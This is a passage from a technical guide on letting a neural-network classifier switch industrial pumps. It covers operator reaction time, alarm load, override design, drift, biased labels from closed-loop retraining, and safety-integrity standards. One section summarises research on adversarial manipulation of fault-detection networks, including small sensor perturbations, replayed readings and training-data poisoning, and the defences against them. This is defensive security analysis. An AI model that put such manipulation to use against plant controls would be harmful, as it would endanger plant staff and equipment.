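for the operator to notice the request, judge it and act. In about 1 fault in 70, the third alarm arrives more than a minute after the fault starts, and the operator has 30 seconds or less.

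Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports an experiment in which professional operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest alarm rate and almost 26 at the highest. The experiment appears to be the one in Buddaraju's *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011), where 25 pipeline and refinery operators ran a simulated pipeline with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes.

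At that speed, 67 seconds is enough for an operator with nothing else to do. But if two alarms are already waiting and each takes 26 seconds, the operator finishes the pump's alarm after 78 seconds, which is 11 seconds too late. In the experiment, a queue formed when 30 alarms arrived in ten minutes, because handling 30 alarms at 26 seconds each takes 13 minutes. The operators also expected a steady stream of alarms, unlike someone on a quiet night shift.

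For real control rooms, the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) assumes an operator needs ten minutes per alarm to assess the situation, correct it and see the measurement recover. The ten minutes include waiting for the plant to respond, so they aren't directly comparable with the 67 seconds.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) considered manual shutdown usable if the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. For failures between these extremes, operators may be able to gain time with actions they have practised until they can do them without thinking. The pump falls in this middle range because an operator can press a familiar button within 67 seconds but can't be expected to diagnose a bearing.

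A 30-second countdown before every switch gives operators time to veto it, but raises the share of faults in which the command comes too late from 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 130. That costs the plant roughly 1,500 euros more a year. If false alarms are independent, the three-alarm rule causes one unnecessary switch in 300 years, so the countdown is a waste of money. If they come in bursts, there are 255 unnecessary switches a year, and vetoing one of them a year would cover the cost of the countdown. However, an operator who has vetoed 200 unnecessary switches will probably veto a necessary one too.

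### The hardest cases with the least practice

Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the easy parts of an operator's job and leaves whatever the designer couldn't automate. The paper draws on earlier studies and plant experience rather than a new experiment, but its argument applies closely to a pump that normally runs without intervention.

An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions. This skill fades without use, so after years of watching a screen the same person may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. When an operator has to take over, something is usually wrong with the plant, so the job calls for more skill than normal running does. Operators also need time to work out what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that those who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for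 the process.

Operators can't realistically replace practice by watching the automation closely. According to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can watch a display attentively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. If five crews take turns at the invented pump's console, each will meet a real fault only about once in five years.

Operators also tend to over-trust a reliable classifier. If almost every request over several years has been correct, they have little reason to check the evidence before pressing "approve". *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance, often called automation bias, as a recognised source of bad outcomes with computerised decision aids. On the pump, a newly loosened cable could cause a run of false requests,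 and an operator who approves by habit would let them all through.

### False alarms and missed faults

Operators also adapt to the kind of error a system makes. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley measured this with 32 students in their 2006 report *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials.

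One group worked without an alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds for students whose alarm missed failures. They were also worse at telling failures from normal trials, and on both measures they did worse than students with no alarm. Even when the alarm was right, they took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.37 for the students whose alarm missed failures, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms.

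Even while the alarm was silent, students who had come to expect false alarms followed the target less accurately than those with a perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce trust in both an alarm's warnings and its silence, whereas misses reduce trust only in its silence.

The students caught 95 percent of the failures that their alarm missed, but they saw a failure about once a minute and knew that the alarm was unreliable. Neither was true of the crews at the pump's console, so the result doesn't by itself justify having the classifier report fewer faults and leave the rest to the operator.

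### How many alarms a console can carry

The American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, are widely used and set limits on alarm rates. According to the IChemE Safety Centre's summary of their targets for large process plants, an operator's console should average about one alarm every ten minutes during normal running, and more than two in that time is poor. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood, which should occupy less than 1 percent of the time. These figures come from the 2016 edition of the standard and the third edition of the guide, so a plant should check its limits against the guide's fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

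One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. The hypothetical pump's 8.6 false alarms a day would use 6 percent of that allowance, and seventeen such pumps would use all of it. A hundred would produce six false alarms every ten minutes, three times the rate that the guidance calls poor.

Bursts are worse because, if every window raises its own alarm, any burst longer than ten windows is an alarm flood by itself. About a third of the bursts assumed earlier are that long. Showing each burst as one alarm with a counter avoids the flood.

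Many consoles have had little room for more alarms. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that, of 37 consoles in refining and petrochemicals, about a third met the target of at most one alarm every ten minutes, about a quarter had between one and two, and the remaining 40 percent or so had more than two.

HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note on human factors, describes what can happen when operators stop believing alarms. In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people, injured eight and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Investigators found, among other problems, that operators routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day. That is only two to three every ten minutes, not far above the limit for "poor".

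The IChemE Safety Centre defines an alarm as something that should indicate a problem needing action from the operator. Applying this definition can reduce the load on operators. A single fault report from the hypothetical classifier doesn't need operator action, so the software should record it silently and raise an alarm only when the decision rule requires a response.

### AI advice in a simulated control room

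Better advice might help operators use their limited time. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested this on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students. One group had an ordinary alarm system, a second had alarms sorted by importance, a third also had procedures on screen, and a fourth had all of this plus an AI assistant. The assistant detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

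One part of the assistant uses expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations to detect deviations, and another, trained by trial and reward, recommends control settings (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*).

In the two simpler scenarios, participants with the assistant reacted and recovered faster than those who had only the sorted alarms and on-screen procedures. In the third, where a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor, the assistant did not clearly improve performance. Two statistical models fitted to the results give effects in opposite directions. In one, the estimated chance of success is 31 percent with the assistant and 52 percent with only the sorted alarms. In the other, it is 45 percent with the assistant and 38 percent without it.

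In the flood, the group with sorted alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group with the ordinary system. Across the experiment, the number of alarms was one of the best predictors of failure, but reaction time did not help predict it. A plant that measures only how quickly operators respond to the classifier could therefore miss a problem with their decisions.

The experiment has limited bearing on the pump because the participants had little control-room experience and the hardest scenario lasted 18 minutes. But it suggests that a plant whose alarm system is overloaded should fix the alarm system before buying an assistant.

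Abbas and colleagues also propose that software should intervene when it predicts that the operator is likely to fail. The better of Amazu and colleagues' two models identified 78 percent of failures, and about one in six of its failure predictions was wrong. It used counts from the whole scenario, so its accuracy in the first minute is unknown. A controller that took over on such a prediction would also need a rule for false alarms about the operator.

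### An override that existed but failed

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s with a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. In each accident, one faulty sensor triggered this powerful automatic action, and the crew had to overrule it. MCAS followed fixed rules rather than using a neural network, so the accidents aren't evidence about classifier errors.

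The pilots could override MCAS in two ways. Switches on the control wheel interrupted it, but if the false reading persisted, it could start again five seconds after the pilots released the switches. A pair of cutout switches disconnected the electric motor that moved the tail, and the pilots then had to turn a wheel by hand to move it.

Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that the Lion Air captain had countered MCAS more than 20 times, but the crew never used the cutout switches. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. A different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft the day before, used the cutout switches and flew on to their destination. But their log entry left out the stall warning and the procedure they had used, so the mechanics and the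 next crew lacked that information.

The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the wheel by hand against the force of the air. The flight data indicate that they reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS had contributed to the crash but objected that Ethiopia's final report gave too little weight to the crew's handling of the aircraft, including its speed.

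In 2019, the board had already criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to an unintended MCAS command, but without the other warnings that a failed sensor would cause. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, while official guidance assumed four.

Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once per event, and limited its commands so that pilots could always counter them with the control column.

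### Building the override

An override has to work when the classifier, its computer or the network has failed. On the invented pump, a wired switch could disconnect the classifier's commands from the controller, and separate hand controls could start each pump. Bainbridge endorsed wired displays for the main process readings, and the pump's flow reading should have one in case the screens go blank. Engineers should test the hand controls under the conditions of a real fault, such as closing a valve by hand against full pressure if someone may have to do that.

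With 67 seconds available, the operator needs to see everything on one screen: the suspected fault, the flow, the motor current, the state of the standby, the time left and what will happen if nobody responds. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors and their own senses. A fitter beside the pump may hear a bad bearing, but walking there from the control room could easily take longer than 67 seconds.

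The display must also show what the classifier is currently allowed to do. An operator who believes it can only advise will be slow to understand why a pump has stopped. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because feedback control can hide a fault until operators can no longer contain it.

After an operator disconnects the classifier, it should stay disconnected until a person reconnects it. A timer that automatically restored its control would repeat the fault in MCAS. People can forget to reconnect it, so the screen should keep showing that it is disconnected, and each shift should tell the next. Leaving it off costs little on this pump, at most 240 euros for a 12-hour night at the earlier estimate of up to 20 euros an hour.

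The log should record each automatic command, the evidence shown to the operator, what the operator did and why. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can tell who or what gave a command. Someone should check whether the operator was right, because a veto doesn't prove that the alarm was false. The agencies also advise buyers to agree with suppliers on when AI features can be disabled, and to leave the operator in control of disabling them.

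Operators who rarely face a real fault need drills. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?* argues that a plant must define the action it expects and the time allowed for it. Drills can test both. By the formula used earlier for a record with no failures, a plant needs 59 successful drills in a row to claim with 95 percent confidence that its operators fail less than 1 time in 20. Some drills should include other alarms and come unannounced, since people do better when they know a test is coming.

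### When the operator is wrong

An override also lets people cancel correct actions. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically. Within minutes, operators cut the flow because a misleading level reading led them to believe that the system was too full. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

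Operators sometimes override automation because they dislike it. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. If operators kept overriding the classifier on the hypothetical pump for this reason, more training might not help, and the engineers should first check how many of the classifier's recent commands were wrong.

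Protection that someone has bypassed and forgotten is harder to notice, because the plant keeps running normally. Suppose the low-flow trip fails on 1 percent of demands. If a fitter bypasses it for a test and leaves it bypassed for one week a year, it will fail on about 2.9 percent. If the bypass were limited to eight hours, each test would add only about 0.1 percentage points.

The IChemE Safety Centre describes a similar limit for "shelved" alarms, which an operator silences temporarily but can return automatically after a set time. A bypass of the protection system should expire in the same way, with a warning beforehand so that an unfinished test doesn't trip the plant. The classifier's authority, by contrast, should return only when a person restores it.

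Permissions for the invented pump could follow the same distinction. (The law sets separate duties for human oversight.)

| Action | Who may take it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel or veto a classifier command | Operator on duty | Flow must continue |
| Disconnect the classifier | Operator on duty | Record the reason |
| Reconnect the classifier | Shift supervisor | Someone has found the cause |
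| Restart a pump after an automatic stop | Operator on duty | A fitter has inspected it |
| Bypass the low-flow trip for a test | Maintenance engineer and shift supervisor together | Time limit, and a person watching the flow |
| Cancel a low-flow trip in progress | Nobody | None |

Anyone standing beside the pump should be able to press its emergency stop, for example if someone's sleeve has caught in the shaft. Neither the classifier nor the control room should be able to cancel that stop. Pressing the button should also start the standby pump, unless someone may be working on it.

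## Keeping the system sound while it runs

A plant approves a classifier based on tests with particular bearings, sensors and operating conditions. Over the next year, fitters replace the bearings, an electrician reroutes a cable and the plant starts making a different product. The network's settings stay the same, but its test results may no longer apply to the machine it controls.

### What changes after approval

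Drift is a classifier's gradual loss of accuracy. Wear on the machine causes it slowly. For example, as a pump's impeller wears down, the controller has to run the pump faster to deliver the same flow, which raises both vibration and motor current.

A repair can suddenly change the data the network receives. An eight-ball bearing with a damaged outer ring typically knocks about 3.2 times per turn of the shaft, and a nine-ball bearing about 3.6 times. If a fitter installs a nine-ball replacement and the network was trained only on eight-ball bearings, the next outer-ring fault will have a rhythm that was not in the training data.

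A new sensor may be noisier than the old one. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) trained three neural networks to recognise 28 faults on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 52 sensor readings. The researchers then moved every reading up or down at random by 6 percent of its standard deviation. Accuracy fell from about 90 percent for all three networks to about 55 percent for two of them and 76 percent for the third. They meant this as a crude attack, but a cheap replacement sensor could have a similar effect.

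New products change the load on a machine. A mill that switches to harder ore, for example, vibrates more even when it has no fault. CISA and ASD's ACSC list changes to the production process among the causes of drift, so production planners need to tell whoever looks after the classifier before they change the product.

### Watching for drift when faults are rare

A rise in false alarms is easy to notice. If the hypothetical pump's rate doubled from 8.6 to 17 a day, engineers would see it in the daily count within a few days. But a fall in the detection probability from 0.95 to 0.5 could go unnoticed for years, because the pump has only one real fault a year. Engineers therefore have to watch for signs of drift that don't depend on real faults.

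Monitoring can start with the classifier's inputs. Software records the average, spread and main frequencies of each signal and compares them with the values recorded at approval for the same speed and load. A common rule flags any statistic more than three standard deviations from its normal value. If the values follow a bell curve, this happens by chance about once in 370 checks, so checking twenty statistics daily produces a false flag about every two or three weeks. A maintenance engineer can handle that many, but the flags shouldn't go to the operator's alarm screen.

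The disturbances an anomaly detector catches depend partly on the statistic it uses. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on altered recordings from a real sodium test loop and from the Tennessee Eastman simulator. A detector that measured how fast readings change did no better than guessing on the real loop when readings were shifted by a constant amount. It also ranked sensors frozen at one value as less suspicious than healthy ones, because a frozen sensor has no noise. Detectors that compare levels found the frozen sensors with AUROCs of 97 to 100 percent. One of these, Hotelling's T², applies the scaled distance from the earlier check for unfamiliar windows directly to the sensor readings. A plant should monitor both levels and variability, and treat unusually low variability as a warning.

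A classifier's inputs can change without making it perform worse. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to separate harmful changes from harmless ones by measuring how much several models disagree on the new data. They report few false warnings for harmless changes. They tested the method on standard benchmarks and hospital records, so it still needs testing on machinery.

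The classifier's scores can also reveal a problem before any alarm sounds. If the typical fault score on a healthy pump rises from 0.02 to 0.2, the margin below the alarm threshold is shrinking. A sudden absence of false alarms can also be a sign of trouble. If false alarms on the hypothetical pump are independent, the chance of a day without one is less than 1 in 5,000, so a dead sensor or a stalled program is the likelier explanation. If they come in bursts, a day without one is ordinary, but the chance of a week without one is only about 1 in 400.

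However, scores can rise either because the classifier is drifting or because a bearing is slowly wearing out and the classifier is working correctly. Someone has to inspect the bearing before anyone adjusts the classifier.

Operators can test detection directly by adding recorded bearing knocks to the day's live vibration and feeding the mixture to a second copy of the classifier that has no connection to the controller. This is a better test than replaying an old fault recording, which shows only that the software still works, because an unchanged network gives the same answer every time. Real faults on the invented pump provide only 12 windows a year, but 20 test windows a day provide 140 a week. The classifier should miss about 7 of those 140, or about 28 if its detection probability has dropped to 0.80.

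This test bypasses the sensor. A small vibrating device on the bearing housing would test the sensor and cable as well, but its vibration only approximates that of a real fault. Neither method covers a fault that nobody has recorded.

Scheduled inspections fill some of that gap. They would almost never catch the invented pump's main fault in progress, because it develops too fast, but a fitter can find a loose mounting or check the sensor against a portable instrument. For slower faults, fitters can open up randomly chosen machines that the classifier classifies as healthy. If they find no faults in 59 of these machines, the plant can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 20 machines classified as healthy has a hidden fault.

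### How the loop spoils its own labels

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend continuously refining models with new plant data to reduce both false alarms and missed faults. This advice is reasonable when the data is labeled correctly, but closed-loop control tends to produce wrong labels.

Suppose the classifier reports a failing bearing and the controller switches pumps. Because the first pump has stopped, nobody will see whether it would have failed. The log shows a fault report, an action and no damage, whether the switch prevented a failure or the report was a false alarm.

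With bursts of false alarms and the three-alarm rule, the invented pump switches correctly once a year and wrongly 255 times. If the software logs every switch as a fault averted, 255 of the 256 fault labels are wrong, and a network retrained on them would mostly learn to classify a loose cable as a failing bearing. At 200,000 euros per missed fault, the log would also show 51.2 million euros of damage prevented, when the classifier had prevented only 200,000 euros of damage and its wrong switches had wasted 510,000.

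Labelling every undamaged pump "healthy" doesn't solve the problem, because the one wrong label out of 256 would be for the year's only real fault.

Even that fault leaves an incomplete record. On average, the three-alarm rule triggers the switch after 33 seconds, and the standby takes over after another 20 seconds. The log therefore contains about five windows of the developing fault instead of twelve. Better protection leaves the plant with fewer examples of a fault's later stages.

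Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. In the usual example, a judge keeps a defendant in jail, so nobody learns whether that person would have fled on bail. Maintenance data had similar gaps before classifiers began to act. According to *SurvCF(t)* (2026), most datasets on machine life contain few failures and many censored records, which end while the machine is still running. Standard methods for censored data usually assume that the reason a record ends is unrelated to the risk of failure. A classifier that stops machines because they look likely to fail breaks that assumption.

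### When a model changes what it predicts

A second problem arises even if the plant observes every outcome. Suppose 40 percent of motors with a certain vibration pattern fail within a month, and servicing a motor always prevents the failure. The first model correctly predicts a 40 percent risk.

If the plant services a share of these motors equal to their predicted 40 percent risk of failure, the other 60 percent go without service and 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent of all the motors fail. A model retrained on the new records predicts a 24 percent risk, so the plant services fewer motors and 30.4 percent fail. With repeated retraining, the predictions settle at about 28.6 percent. This is accurate for the fleet as the plant now treats it, but an unserviced motor still has a 40 percent risk.

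If the plant instead services every motor with a predicted risk above 10 percent, none fail. The retrained model then predicts no risk, so the plant stops servicing the motors and 40 percent fail again. With each retraining, the failure rate alternates between 0 and 40 percent indefinitely.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved that when risk scores of the kind used in healthcare are repeatedly retrained, they settle if people respond to them weakly enough, and otherwise tend towards an oscillation between two values. They also showed that a better-fitting method can produce worse observed performance, so an organisation might reject an improved model because it appeared to do worse in use.

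Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a more general theory. Let θ be the model's settings and D(θ) the data that arise when people act on that model. Its performative risk is its average error on those data:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest risk when each model is measured on the data it gives rise to. A performatively stable model can differ from the optimal one, but no other model does better on the data the stable model gives rise to, so retraining on those data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere, like a bowl) and a small change in the model's parameters θ changes the data only slightly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.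 *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) summarises the standard requirement as data that respond weakly to the model relative to the curvature of the loss.

After deployment, the data reflect both the machine's behavior and the classifier's actions, and a retrained network learns both. A network can be stable, in that it perfectly fits the data collected while it is in control, but not optimal, because a different network would serve the plant better.

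The convergence theorem applies here only by analogy. A neural network's loss isn't bowl-shaped in its parameters, and with a fixed threshold a tiny change in a score can decide whether a pump switches. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same model twice produces the same data, which is false for a machine that has worn in between. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) drop this assumption by letting the data depend on the current state as well as the model. That is closer to a wearing pump, although they study groups of people who adapt to a classifier at different speeds, and a pump's bearings don't adapt strategically.

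*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, covers cases where several decision-makers retrain at once and each influences part of the data. Classifiers that control pumps on a shared pipe are in a similar position. Retraining them all on the same day would make it hard to find the cause of any later change.

### Getting labels the plant can trust

The most useful remedy is to inspect the machine after every automatic action and to keep the fitter's findings separate from the classifier's output.

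| What the plant knows after an action | Label | Use in retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A fitter found the reported damage | Confirmed fault | Yes |
| A fitter found different damage | Confirmed fault, renamed | Yes, and counted as a wrong diagnosis |
| A fitter found a sound pump and a loose cable | Confirmed false alarm | Yes, as a healthy pump with a bad signal |
| A fitter found slight wear that may not explain the alarm | Unresolved | Not until someone settles it |
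| Nobody looked | Presumed fault | No |

For the hypothetical pump, the 2,000-euro cost of an unnecessary switch already includes an inspection. With 255 unnecessary switches a year, fitters would make about five fruitless visits a week. If their instructions told them to check the cable, they would probably discover that it was loose on the first visit.

An inspection can't always show what would have happened if a pump had kept running, so the plant can also delay some shutdowns. Once the standby carries the flow, the controller can leave the suspect pump running for ten minutes. A real fault would cause damage well within that time. With bursts, about 1 switch in 256 is genuine, and a wrecked pump costs 20,000 euros, so the expected loss from each delay is about 78 euros. If false alarms were rare, most switches would be genuine and the same delay would usually destroy a pump. The plant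 also has to rule out delays wherever a breaking machine could injure someone.

Software should choose the delayed cases at random. Operators would tend to pick the alarms that looked harmless, which would make the classifier look worse than it is. If the software delays one switch in ten, each observed outcome represents ten switches.

Liley and colleagues suggest a hold-out set, a group of cases in which nobody acts on the classifier's score. For one hypothetical pump, going without the classifier's protection for a year would cost an expected 200,000 euros, so a hold-out set is better suited to cheap machines whose faults develop slowly.

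Another approach estimates the missing outcomes. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) uses one neural network to estimate what would have happened to each machine under other maintenance frequencies, and trains a second on the real and estimated outcomes. The paper describes selection bias as solved at that point, but the estimates are only as good as the recorded machine characteristics. If fitters serviced some machines more often because those machines sounded bad, and nobody recorded the sound, the estimates will be wrong. A plant shouldn't store such estimates as confirmed labels.

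### Releasing a retrained version

A version of the classifier should include everything between the sensor and the command: the network, the scaling of its inputs, the window length, the calibration, the thresholds and the decision rule. Engineers should freeze these together, number the version and keep a copy of the training data. Changing even one threshold creates a new version, because the machine will behave differently.

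Every candidate version first has to pass regression tests, which check that it still handles the cases the old version handled. The test library should contain each confirmed fault, each known source of false alarms and the corrupted sensor signals from the original tests. An average score isn't enough, because it can rise even when the new version misses faults the old one caught. If the old version catches 95 of 100 recorded faults and the new one catches 96, the new one may catch four that the old one missed but miss three that it caught. Engineers should explain every such loss before release. They also have to update the library when the plant changes its sensors, since the old recordings no longer resemble the live signal.

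The candidate then runs in shadow mode beside the active version. Both versions will give most windows the same label, so staff can concentrate on the disagreements. Shadow mode has the same limits as in the original trial, so when the new version first takes control, it should also be allowed only to start the standby, and it should run on one machine before the whole fleet.

Plant staff should decide in advance what would trigger a rollback to the previous version, for example two unnecessary switches in a week. The old version must still work with the current sensors, or the rollback will add a second problem. During the change, the controller should ignore the classifier and keep every latched stop. It should also clear any partial count of alarms, so that two alarms from one version and one from the other don't add up to a switch.

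Some classifiers can update themselves while running, and this needs strict limits. Consider a simple monitor that raises an alarm when vibration is more than 2 mm/s above a baseline. If vibration rises by 0.1 mm/s a day, a fixed baseline gives an alarm after about 20 days. Now let the baseline move a tenth of the way towards the current reading every day. The gap between them approaches

0.1 / 0.1 = 1 mm/s

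and stays there, so the alarm never sounds, however badly the machine shakes. A neural network that keeps adapting to recent "healthy" data can absorb a slow fault in the same way. Each update also leaves the plant with a version that nobody has tested. A safer arrangement lets software prepare an updated version but requires a person to release it. If some automatic adjustment is unavoidable, such as a correction for water temperature, it needs fixed outer limits that no update can move. (The law has its own provisions for systems that change after sale.)

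### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker may also alter the data to make a classifier report a false fault or hide a real one. Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested how little change this takes, assuming the attacker could alter readings on their way to the classifier. In some tests the attacker also knew the network's internals, and in others could see only its inputs and outputs.

Attackers with full knowledge of the network cut its accuracy from about 90 percent to between 46 and 54 percent without changing any reading by more than 3 percent of its standard deviation. Attackers who saw only inputs and outputs did almost as well, cutting accuracy to between 52 and 54 percent. Keeping the network's design secret is therefore a weak defence.

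The defences that worked against the widest range of attacks made the classifier less accurate on clean data. Training on many altered examples kept accuracy at 71 to 77 percent under every attack tested, but for one network it cut accuracy on clean data from 90 to 77 percent. Passing the readings through a second network that tries to remove alterations reduced clean accuracy by the same amount. With either defence, the classifier would make more than twice as many errors in daily use, even if the plant were never attacked. Defences that reduced clean accuracy less were weak against some attacks. One kept accuracy above 80 percent against two attacks that use the network's internals, but accuracy fell to about 30 percent against an attacker who had access only to inputs and outputs. A combination of two methods kept 89 percent accuracy on clean data but dropped to between 39 and 44 percent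 under the strongest version of one attack.

These results come from recorded simulations in which the classifier controlled nothing, and accuracy doesn't show whether an attacker could force a particular action. Blakely's experiment gives reason for caution about simulator results in general. It tested detectors that look for abnormal readings without naming a fault, and allowed each a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per decision, the same as in the invented pump example. On the simulator, the better of two neural detectors flagged about 90 percent or more of the altered readings in two of seven kinds of disturbance. On the real plant, it flagged at most about 12 percent in any of nine kinds. The best of the older statistical methods still flagged nearly all the altered readings there in seven of the nine.

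The two processes differ in other ways besides one being real and the other simulated, so the experiment can't show that simulation caused the gap. The test periods also overlapped with the training data, and Blakely didn't tune the disturbances to evade the detectors, whereas a determined attacker would. Replaying old readings in place of live ones evaded nearly every detector on both processes. Statistical methods can hardly detect this because the readings are genuine. Cryptographically signing each sensor message, with a time or sequence number included, can expose the replay, provided the attacker doesn't control the sensor itself.

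Protecting the path from the sensor to the classifier is usually a better first step than hardening the neural network, because it doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend access controls, encryption and regular tests by people acting as attackers. The plant should also monitor sensor readings before any software smooths or replaces them. *Fault Tolerance vs. Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* found that masking faults to keep a process stable significantly reduced the share of attacks detected in Tennessee Eastman data.

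Limits on the classifier's authority reduce the harm a successful attacker can do. The hypothetical pump's low-flow switch has its own wiring, so false vibration readings can't disable it. A cap of, say, two automatic changeovers between pumps a day, after which an operator must approve each one, would stop an attacker from wearing out both pumps overnight.

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data instead of the live readings. Pozdnyakov and colleagues describe this threat but don't test it. They consider altered live readings more dangerous because altering them doesn't require an insider. Automatic retraining on live data weakens that distinction, because anyone who can alter a reading can then alter a training example. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn about inadvertent poisoning, and the 255 false "faults averted" would be an example.

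Admitting only confirmed labels to the training set helps against both kinds. So does testing every candidate version against a reference set of faults, kept on a separate system that the live data can't reach. The plant should also record the dates of the training data with each version. If engineers later discover manipulation, they can then identify the versions trained on the affected data, return to the last version trained before the manipulation began, and discard the suspect readings.

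## Meeting the safety standards and the law

Freezing each version of the classifier, testing it and wiring a separate trip make a machine safer. Under safety standards and the law, the plant may also have to account for these measures to outsiders, such as an assessor, an insurer or an inspector after an accident. The evidence they need depends largely on how far the plant relies on the classifier to keep people safe.

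### How the standards grade a safety function

IEC 61508 grades a safety function by how often it fails dangerously, meaning that it doesn't act when it should. The measure is the average probability of failure on demand for a function that has to act once a year or less, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for one that acts more often or all the time.

| SIL | Failures per demand (acts once a year or less) | Dangerous failures per hour (acts more often) | Comparable ISO 13849 level |
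|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | b or c |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | d |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | e |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | None |

Some industries have their own versions. IEC 61511 covers process plants such as refineries and uses the same four levels. IEC 62061 covers the control systems of machinery and stops at SIL 3. ISO 13849 also covers machinery but grades functions from a to e, where level a falls below SIL 1. Designers who use it pick the required level from the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could avoid it.

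Suppose the hypothetical pump's low-flow trip develops a hidden dangerous failure once in 50 years on average, and a fitter tests it once a year. A failure then goes unnoticed for about half a year, so the trip is out of action for

0.5 / 50 = 1 percent

of the time. This is the failure probability assumed earlier, and it lies at the edge of SIL 1. Monthly tests would cut it to about 0.08 percent, a SIL 3 figure. The plant still couldn't claim SIL 3, because the standard also requires a suitable hardware design, often with redundant parts, and a development process strict enough to keep out design errors.

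If the classifier's errors are independent, its chance of missing the deadline under the three-alarm rule is 1 in 1,700, which is also in the SIL 3 range. If its misses all fall on the same kind of fault, the chance is 5 percent, which is in the SIL 1 range.

A plant can also count a control system without a SIL toward its risk reduction. Suppose the cooled equipment could injure someone if it kept running without flow, and the plant accepts such an event at most once in 1,000 years. With one pump fault a year, the safeguards together must fail on no more than 1 fault in 1,000, but the trip alone fails on 1 in 100. IEC 61511 allows a plant to claim up to a tenfold reduction in risk from its ordinary controls, so the classifier's automatic switch could provide the remaining factor of ten. The plant would have to show that the switch works on at least 9 faults in 10, and that it is independent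 of both the trip and the cause of the fault.

### Why a trained network fits badly

IEC 61508 treats a software error as a systematic failure. The same input gives the same wrong result every time, so adding a second identical computer doesn't prevent the failure. Part 3 therefore covers how developers write software. They specify what it must do, divide the specification into modules, write the code, and check each step against the one before. The low-flow trip's specification might be one sentence with a flow limit in it, and a reviewer can find the line of code that implements it.

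A trained network has no line of code for each fault it recognises. In the bearing classifier built by Pubalan and colleagues, the templates in the first two layers contain about 109,000 numbers, and no reviewer can point to the ones that are used to detect outer-ring damage at reduced speed. The nearest thing to a specification is the set of labelled recordings, but these don't specify how the network should behave in conditions that nobody recorded.

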